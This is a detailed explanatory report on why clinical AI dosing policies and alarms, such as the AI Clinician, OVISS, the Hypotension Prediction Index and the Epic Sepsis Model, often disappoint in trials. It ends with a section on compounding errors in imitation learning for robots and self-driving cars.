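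That average combined different results for Black patients and other patients. Among Black patients, who made up about a quarter of COAG participants, INR was in range 35.2% of the time with gene-based dosing and 43.5% with the clinical formula. Among other patients, gene-based dosing did slightly better, though not significantly. The most likely cause is that the gene-based formula left out relevant gene variants. Fülöp and colleagues note that several *CYP2C9* variants found mainly in people of African descent are often missing from formulas developed on Europeans or Asians. Carriers of these variants tend to need less warfarin than such a formula predicts, so they get too much.

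Gene-based dosing can still do better than a good clinical formula. In the GIFT trial, which Gage, Bass and colleagues reported in 2017, about 1,600 older patients started warfarin around hip or knee surgery. Major bleeding, a very high INR, a clot or death occurred in 10.8% of patients with gene-based dosing and 14.7% with clinical dosing. Most of the difference was in high INRs. GIFT used genes to guide the dose for up to 11 days, compared with five in COAG. About nine in ten of GIFT's patients were white.

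Predicting a stable dose accurately is also different from keeping a patient's INR in range. Doctors correct the dose once the first INR results arrive, whatever the starting dose was, so an accurate first guess can help for only a few days or weeks. A retrospective test that measures the error in the predicted dose doesn't account for these corrections.

Newer warfarin research still relies mostly on past records. Of the 14 machine-learning studies that Fülöp and colleagues reviewed, 11 were retrospective and only three reported any safety outcomes. One model had an average error of 1.0 milligram a day, compared with 1.3 for physicians, but both averaged 1.8 on patients from elsewhere. After one hospital put a model into use, the share of patients who went home with an INR in range rose from 47.5% to 61.1%, but the later group had only 18 patients, so the rise could easily be chance.

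### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is the best-known dosing policy learned from hospital records. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses for a patient with sepsis. Its developers built 500 candidate policies from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

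The developers offered evidence that the policy would do better than clinicians. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. Using importance sampling, the developers also estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival.

That estimate was too high to take literally. Death and survival are 200 points apart, so a gain of 27.6 points corresponds to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only 16.4% of patients in the test hospitals died in hospital, so better doses of fluid and vasopressor would have had to prevent most of those deaths, including those of patients who were dying from something else.

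Earlier that year, Gottesman and colleagues had shown that both kinds of evidence can mislead, though they didn't test the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* and disputed the claim that the system had learned optimal treatment.

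In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues looked for dangerous recommendations instead of estimating survival. The team, which included some of the policy's developers, defined four hazards and counted how often clinicians had chosen them when they could.

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|
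| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Clinicians made 21,489 decisions classed as hazardous. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and a version retrained with a penalty for such decisions would have made 18,929. These improvements are modest, and the measure is uncertain. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have decided to tolerate it. If so, some of the "hazards" were reasonable decisions based on facts the records don't contain.

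The same study estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5 and that of the clinicians at 0. If survival still scored 100 and death −100, those values would mean roughly one death in 400 patients under the policy and one in two under the clinicians. But in the database that supplied the records, only 18.9% of the original study's patients had died within 90 days. The count of hazards is more useful because it doesn't depend on these estimates.

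As of early December 2026, no published trial had tested whether the AI Clinician improves patients' outcomes, so its effect on them is unknown. Its developers have studied how doctors react to it. In an experiment published in 2023 by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, its suggestions strongly influenced what 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for patients described on a screen. The developers also planned to run it on live cases, first in shadow mode, recording its output without acting on it, and then showing its advice at the bedside.

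### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

CLOVERS, published in 2023, is one of two large trials relevant to the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. It assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to a restricted or a liberal fluid strategy for 24 hours. The restricted group received about two litres less fluid and got vasopressors earlier. By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted group had died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the liberal group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

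Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) reported the second trial, ARISE FLUIDS, whose analysis covered 963 patients at 51 sites with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. One group stopped receiving large volumes of fluid and started vasopressors at once. The other group got more fluid first, then vasopressors later if needed. The first group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours, and 86.5% got a vasopressor, compared with 67.6% of the other group.

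Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of patients given early vasopressors had died, compared with 14.4% of those given more fluid (relative risk 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). Fluid in the lungs was less common with early vasopressors, at 0.6% against 5.0%, although staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have reported it more readily in the fluids group.

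Neither trial tested the AI Clinician. Both gave everyone in a group the same broad strategy for the first day, while the AI Clinician adjusts its recommended doses for each patient every four hours. Some patients may do better with less fluid and others with more, and a policy that matched doses to those differences might still save lives. But the trials make it unlikely that a general shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors would produce a benefit close to the one estimated in 2018. A benefit that large would have to come from matching treatment to individual patients, and the records provide the least reliable evidence about which patients need which treatment.

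### Vasopressin for almost everyone

A more recent policy makes a simpler decision, recommending every hour either starting vasopressin or waiting. Doctors often add vasopressin in septic shock when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, isn't enough, but guidelines don't settle when to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned the policy from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then applied it to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

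The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while clinicians had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Importance sampling also favoured the rule.

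OVISS used more hospitals and more checks than most studies of this kind. For example, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether agreement with the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which it couldn't plausibly cause. They found no significant association in this test or a similar one. But both confidence intervals included an odds ratio of 1.23, which is as strong an association as the reported benefit (0.81) in the opposite direction, so the tests could have missed a bias as large as that benefit.

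However, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or discounted later rewards more heavily. Clinicians and the rule both chose vasopressin at some point for 2,362 patients, but they started it in the same hour for only 338.

The E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor that raised both the chance of agreement and the risk of death by 46% could explain away the result. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues also mention that patients given vasopressin early may have received closer attention from staff, which could itself improve survival.

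How ill patients are also complicates comparisons of early and late treatment. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) reports that patients died more often if they started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or at higher levels of lactate, which rises in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. Rimawi attributes the higher death rate to how ill these patients were when they started vasopressin, not to the exact timing.

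A much smaller study shows how easily agreement with a rule can look beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covered 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. OVISS recommended starting below this threshold in more than half of the cases where it advised vasopressin. Yet agreement with the hospital's protocol was also associated with fewer deaths (30.6% against 52.6%), and this held after adjustment for recorded severity.

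The two results conflict less than they seem to. The study's percentages imply that doctors withheld vasopressin from about 38 of the 57 patients treated against the protocol despite a high norepinephrine dose, and OVISS would usually advise against withholding it too. They also imply that about 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol never reached the norepinephrine threshold. Those patients had milder shock by the protocol's measure, and doctors followed the protocol by not giving them vasopressin. de Nadal warns that confounding by indication may remain and that the study can't establish causation.

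Randomised trials of vasopressin itself are less encouraging. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading clinical AI studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) and calls the benefit in OVISS higher than expected. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio exaggerates a change in risk when deaths are common. About 41% of the OVISS test patients died, so an odds ratio of 0.81 over the whole stay would mean a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside the trials' interval. Most of these trials also compared vasopressin with other treatment, whereas OVISS is mainly about when to start it.

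There is some trial evidence for starting vasopressin early. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, the VASST trial of 778 patients found no overall survival benefit, but among those with less severe shock, 35.8% of the vasopressin group died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of the norepinephrine group. This subgroup result is a good reason to run a trial, but Kalimouttou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.10 for the test of whether vasopressin's effect differed between the subgroups.

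Some readers have already taken OVISS as proof. In CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah concluded that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". But Kalimouttou and colleagues, who conducted OVISS, called for randomised trials before bedside use.

The VASSPR trial directly tests when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Each hospital alternates monthly between recommending the drug once a patient's norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and recommending it at 0.4. The trial's *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, with deaths within 28 days as the main outcome. The planned size is 2,050 patients, according to *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR)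 Trial*, an entry in PRECIS-2's database of trial designs. The investigators had not published results by early December 2026.

Even then, VASSPR won't test the OVISS rule, which also uses organ function, lactate and time since shock began. Doctors may not follow the recommended threshold, so the groups' treatment may differ less than the thresholds do. The trial may also miss a modest benefit, because if about 35% of patients die, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates will extend at least 4 percentage points either way. But if early vasopressin does no better than late vasopressin in the trial, the case for giving it to 87% of patients will be much weaker.

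### Where automated dosing has worked

Automatic insulin dosing is the clearest success. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared an automatic insulin system with a pump and glucose sensor that patients managed themselves. Over six months, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% for the 112 people using the automatic system and stayed at 59% for the other 56.

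Software that advises on insulin settings has also succeeded in a trial. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) assigned 108 young people with type 1 diabetes to have their pump settings adjusted on the advice of either software or specialist physicians. Blood glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for showing that the software was no worse.

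These insulin systems had several advantages over the sepsis policies. A glucose sensor gives a reading every few minutes, so an automatic system can reduce or stop insulin soon after a dose proves too large. A sepsis policy that aims for survival gets one result per patient, too late to help that patient. Developers could also limit the insulin dose and test the systems in closed-loop simulators based on measured physiology, such as the UVA/Padova simulator that Frost and colleagues used. They didn't have to infer insulin's effect solely from doctors' past choices.

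Policies learned from records have had some success with insulin too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Guangyu Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on hospital records and tried it on 16 inpatients. The patients' average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no comparison group, and doctors would expect glucose to fall in patients admitted for treatment, so it shows that the policy was workable but not that it was better than ordinary care.

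Anaemia treatment provides a closer comparison with the failures. Barbieri, Molina and colleagues (2016) studied 752 dialysis patients at three clinics before and after staff began using software that predicted each patient's response to a dose of darbepoetin, the drug used in TREAT. The share of haemoglobin readings on target rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, while the typical dose fell by about a quarter. Other changes over the two years could explain part of this. Finding the dose that will reach a given haemoglobin level is also much easier than finding the level at which patients live longest, as the earlier record studies tried to do, because staff can check the result with the next blood test.

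Insulin dosing in intensive care shows why the choice of target needs its own trial. Patients there with high blood glucose die more often, and an influential 2001 trial at one Belgian hospital found that strict control saved lives. NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients published in 2009, used a computerised dosing algorithm to compare a strict glucose target with a looser one. The strict group had lower glucose, but 27.5% of them died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the other group.

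## Why did medical alarms that looked accurate disappoint in use?

Unlike a dosing rule, an alarm leaves the choice of treatment to staff. It helps a patient only if its forecast is right, gives staff information they don't already have, and leads them to act in a way that improves the patient's health. An AUC measures only the forecast's accuracy, and the choice of test cases can inflate the AUC. Two widely used alarms show how an alarm can fail to meet the other conditions: the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure during surgery, and the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis.

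### How the choice of cases inflated an AUC

Patients whose blood pressure falls too low during surgery (hypotension) are more likely to suffer kidney injury or heart damage afterwards, or to die. The American medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to give early warning. Its software analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and produces a score from 0 to 100. A score of 85 or more is supposed to indicate that mean arterial pressure will soon drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

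*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2022) describes the index's original validation on 554 surgical and intensive-care patients. The AUC was 0.97 five minutes before hypotension and 0.95 fifteen minutes before. But the developers counted a period as free of hypotension only if the pressure was above 75 mmHg, and left out patients whose pressure stayed between 65 and 75 without falling further.

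To see how this affects the score, suppose an alarm goes off whenever the current pressure is 75 mmHg or lower, and a researcher tests it on 300 moments during surgery.

| Current pressure | Hypotension followed | No hypotension followed |
|---|---|---|
| 66 to 75 mmHg (alarm) | 80 | 80 |
| Above 75 mmHg (no alarm) | 20 | 120 |

On all 300 moments, the alarm has an AUC of 0.70, and half of its alerts are right. If the researcher leaves out the 80 moments when the pressure was lowish but no hypotension followed, the AUC rises to 0.90 and every alert is right. The researcher has removed all the false alarms by using the outcome to choose the test cases. An anaesthetist can't leave those moments out, because nobody knows in advance which patients' pressure will stay at 70.

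The effect on the real index was probably smaller. Davies and colleagues included pressures between 65 and 75 in a later study of 255 patients and still found an AUC of 0.93 five minutes ahead and 0.88 fifteen minutes ahead. But anaesthetists already see the current blood pressure on their monitors, so the index is useful only if it predicts better than that reading.

### An alarm that mostly repeats the blood pressure

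The developers chose their training data in the same way. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* that this mainly trained the software to predict hypotension from current pressure. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the index and the pressure at the same moment had a rank correlation of 0.99. The index passes 85 at about the time the pressure falls to 71–73 mmHg. Several studies found almost identical AUCs for the index and current pressure.

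*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the index with simple pressure alarms in 91 patients in Amsterdam. The anaesthetists couldn't see the index during these operations.

| Alert | Followed by hypotension | Average warning when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 31% | 2.4 minutes |
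| Index stays at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 56% | 2.6 minutes |
| Pressure falls below 72 mmHg | 27% | 2.2 minutes |
| Pressure falls below 75 mmHg | 20% | 3.5 minutes |

The sustained index alert was right much more often than the pressure alarms. But the pressure alarms did about as well when Rellum and colleagues required the pressure to stay low for 40 seconds too. The advantage came from waiting to see whether the drop lasted, which any monitor could be programmed to do.

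The warnings also gave only two and a half minutes' notice, which is enough time to inject a vasopressor but may not be enough to find out why the blood pressure is falling.

### True alarms that look false

An alarm's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are followed by the predicted event. It can be low even when the AUC is high, because most moments in surgery don't precede hypotension. In the original validation, the index detected 88% of events fifteen minutes ahead and correctly gave no warning in 87% of the other cases. Suppose hypotension is fifteen minutes away in 50 of every 1,000 moments. The index would give 44 correct alerts and about 124 false ones, so 26% of its alerts would be right.

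Published values vary widely. Michard and colleagues cite 13% from an independent study of 23 patients, about 30% from two larger studies, and 62% from a study that hid the index from staff. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite 80% and 83% from studies that measured pressure with a finger cuff.

These figures are hard to interpret partly because each successful treatment makes a correct alert look false. Suppose the index gives 100 alerts, and 60 of these patients would develop hypotension without treatment. The anaesthetists treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. Hypotension then follows only 20 alerts, so 80% of the alerts appear to be false, although only 40% were.

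Hiding the index from staff reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since anaesthetists can still see the pressure falling and treat it. Rellum and colleagues tried to exclude treated patients by looking for sudden rises from below 70 mmHg, but this would miss a patient given a vasopressor at 72 mmHg. Michard and colleagues estimate that between one third and two thirds of alerts are false.

False alerts can harm patients if staff act on them, because fluids and vasopressors have side effects. Some studies found more high blood pressure in patients monitored with the index, probably because of overtreatment.

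### The trial in 28 hospitals

The largest trial of the index tested whether using it protects patients' kidneys. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) randomised 958 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed 917. All were having planned abdominal surgery, and all were at least 65 or had serious illnesses. In one group, an index above 80 triggered a protocol that helped the anaesthetist choose between fluid, a vasopressor and a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. In the other group, anaesthetists followed their usual practice without the index.

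| Outcome | With the index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For kidney injury, the risk ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49.

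The anaesthetists seem to have acted on the alerts, since 89% of patients in the index group received drugs to support their circulation, compared with 77% under usual care. But the investigators didn't collect blood pressures during surgery or record how closely staff followed the protocol, so the trial can't show whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

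The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The investigators planned it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic. If hypotension caused a third of these injuries and using the index prevented half of the hypotension, kidney injury would fall from 7.0% to about 5.8%. A trial would need roughly 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

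Inexperience probably doesn't explain the result, because every hospital had used the index before. Nearly half of the usual-care group had another kind of advanced monitoring, which could have hidden a benefit, but leaving those patients out didn't change the result. Edwards had no part in the trial, although several investigators had received fees from the company. No larger trial of the index appears to have been published by early December 2026.

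### Was blood pressure the wrong target?

Smaller trials did measure hypotension, and usually found less of it. The table shows how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation. Sidiropoulou and colleagues included the first three trials in their review. The fourth, *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, studied women having planned caesareans.

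| Trial | Patients | With the index | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 60 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 204 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Caesarean trial | 96 | 0.24 | 1.67 |

Maheshwari and colleagues attributed their result to the short warning time, the complexity of the protocol and staff not following it. There may also have been little hypotension left to prevent, since patients given usual care in their trial already had about as little as patients treated using the index did in the trials by Wijnberge and Tsoumpa.

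*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. In the trials that measured how long hypotension lasted, using the index reduced it by about 20 minutes per operation. Rates of kidney injury (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13), complications (1.10, 0.83 to 1.46) and death did not differ significantly. The kidney result depends heavily on the 28-hospital trial, which supplied 917 of the 1,310 patients in that analysis.

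The index itself may account for only part of the 20 minutes. Anaesthetists knew which patients were in the index group and may have watched their pressure more closely. Most of the trials also compared the index and a treatment protocol with usual care, so a pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg with the same protocol might have done equally well. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a pilot trial in face and throat surgery, had a third group with a treatment protocol but no index. Hypotension fell significantly only in the index group, even though staff followed its protocol just 71% of the time. This suggests that an early trigger helps, though it may not have to be the index.

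Hypotension in these trials is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates are useful because they occur often and are quick to measure. *Year in Review 2025* describes a lung-surgery trial of 150 patients in which the index reduced hypotension. Five patients in the index group had kidney injury, compared with three under standard care. The trial was large enough to show a change in blood pressure, but eight cases of kidney injury are far too few to show whether the index affected the kidneys.

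A surrogate is a good guide only if changing it also changes the real outcome. The case for preventing hypotension rests largely on records in which patients with low blood pressure did worse, but those patients may also have been frailer or lost more blood. Haematocrit targets in kidney disease had the same weakness. Michard and colleagues note that trials and meta-analyses of higher blood-pressure targets haven't shown less illness or fewer deaths.

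Some trials did find benefits. In the 2017 INPRESS trial, patients whose pressure target was tailored to their normal pressure had less organ damage after major surgery. The comparison group had a low target and received vasopressors differently, so the benefit may not have come from the tailoring. Still, the result makes it plausible that pressure matters and that a single threshold of 65 mmHg is too crude. Women in the caesarean trial also had less nausea and vomiting with the index. Low pressure can cause nausea within minutes during a caesarean, so it's a better surrogate for nausea than for kidney injury days later.

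### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals. Its first sepsis model, used by hundreds of hospitals, regularly calculated a risk score for each patient from those records. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

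Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

About 7% of these stays involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model detected 33% of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. In 1,000 stays, it would therefore flag about 190 patients, 23 of whom would have sepsis, and miss another 47 who had it.

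Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. People who repeatedly check patients and find nothing wrong may start to ignore the alarm, even when it is correct, a problem known as alert fatigue. The Michigan study counted alerts but didn't measure how staff responded to them, so it can't show how much fatigue the model caused.

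### Labels that encode clinicians' suspicion

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the gap mainly on the labels Epic used for training. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis clinicians missed could be labelled as not having it.

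The first model's predictors included antibiotics, which a doctor who suspected sepsis might already have ordered. Its score could therefore rise because the doctor was already treating the patient, and the resulting alert would be correct but useless.

A 2024 study of 77,000 adults at Michigan's hospitals measured how much this matters. The first three results below come from University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, and the last comes from 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*.

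| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. A hospital that measured accuracy only over the whole stay would have thought it had an excellent alarm, although staff could learn almost nothing from the score until they had begun to act.

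Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, because the company and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's calculations were sound under its own definition, but hospitals buy an early-warning system to find sepsis that staff haven't yet noticed, and that definition couldn't be used to measure whether the system did so.

One study did find that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would fall without any more patients surviving.

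### Epic's newer model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

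False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the software flagged had sepsis. These figures count each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Counting individual scores, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

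Staff could see the alerts during this study, which may have made the model look better than it was. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore be counted as correct partly because staff had responded to it. The opposite happens when treatment prevents hypotension, because a correct alert then looks false. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that any such effect was small.

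Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new model in shadow mode on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 by two other common definitions. It was no lower before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, at least by the training definition. But it dropped to 0.75 before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

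Easy cases raised the overall score here too. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by patients who went home, and 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms in this group, 36% of patients would have triggered an alert, and about one in five alerts would have been correct.

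The new model is clearly better than the old one at predicting sepsis, but neither study tested whether it helps patients. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Sepsis alarms that may have helped

The best-known favourable results come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. As part of the routine, the system asks a clinician to assess each flagged patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by the system before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded severity, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

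Nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when the signs of sepsis were clear, or when the ward was quiet and they had time to give better care. Patients with confusing symptoms may have waited longer and been harder to treat. On the other hand, clinicians may have reached the sickest patients first, which would make the benefit look too small. The study also had no comparison group without the alarm, so even if a quick response saved lives, the result doesn't show how many of those patients would have been treated just as quickly without it.

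A small randomised trial provides stronger evidence that a sepsis alarm can change care. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care with an early-warning flag, which also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. They spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under usual care. That gain is surprisingly large for antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, so it needs confirmation in a larger trial at more than one hospital.

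## Why do robots and self-driving cars do worse live than on recorded data?

The software in a self-driving car or a robot arm acts directly on its own output, often several times a second, and each action changes what its sensors pick up next. One mistake can put it in a situation that its training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another.

Many of these policies learn by imitation. An expert, usually a person, does the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, then fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the readings. It needs no reward or trial and error. Developers often run an open-loop test, which checks how well the model's actions match the expert's on recordings left out of training.

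### How small errors add up

Suppose a driving policy makes the wrong choice at 1% of steps. On a recording of 100 steps, it makes about one wrong choice, which has no consequences because the recording continues as the expert drove. On the road, suppose the first wrong choice takes the car off course and the policy never recovers, because the recordings contained no examples of how to do so. The chance that the car is still on course after t steps is 0.99^t, so the expected number of off-course steps in a 100-step drive is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t from t = 1 to 100, which is about 37.

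| Steps in the drive | Wrong steps on a recording | Off-course steps live, with no recovery | Off-course steps live, if each error costs at most five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | Up to 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | Up to 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | Up to 50 |

Without recovery, a drive of 100 steps has about 19 times as many off-course steps as a drive of 20. Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on this growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). If a policy has error rate ε in the situations the expert meets, and each of T steps has a loss between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, this is because the chance of an error at some point is at most Tε, and an error can spoil at most T steps.

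This is a worst case, and a car that drifts a few centimetres on a wide road may come to no harm. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems the number of bad steps does grow with the square of T. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100, so every step could be bad without exceeding the limit. To guarantee an average of no more than one bad step per 100-step run, the error rate on recordings would have to be 1 in 10,000 or lower.

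### Letting the policy make its mistakes in training

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy does the task. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
3. A new policy learns from the old recordings and the new answers together.
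4. The developers repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the last column of the table, u is five steps. If the expert can't undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

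One test used a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. With behaviour cloning, recording more laps of human driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings didn't show how to get away from one.

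DAgger is harder to use on a real road because somebody has to let a half-trained policy drive. Developers can instead create examples of recovery. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the driving system ChauffeurNet learned partly from artificially disturbed recordings. In a simulator, a developer can add noise to the expert's controls and record how the expert corrects the car. The noise is similar to the test signal that engineers add to a plant's controller.

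### Newer results on long tasks

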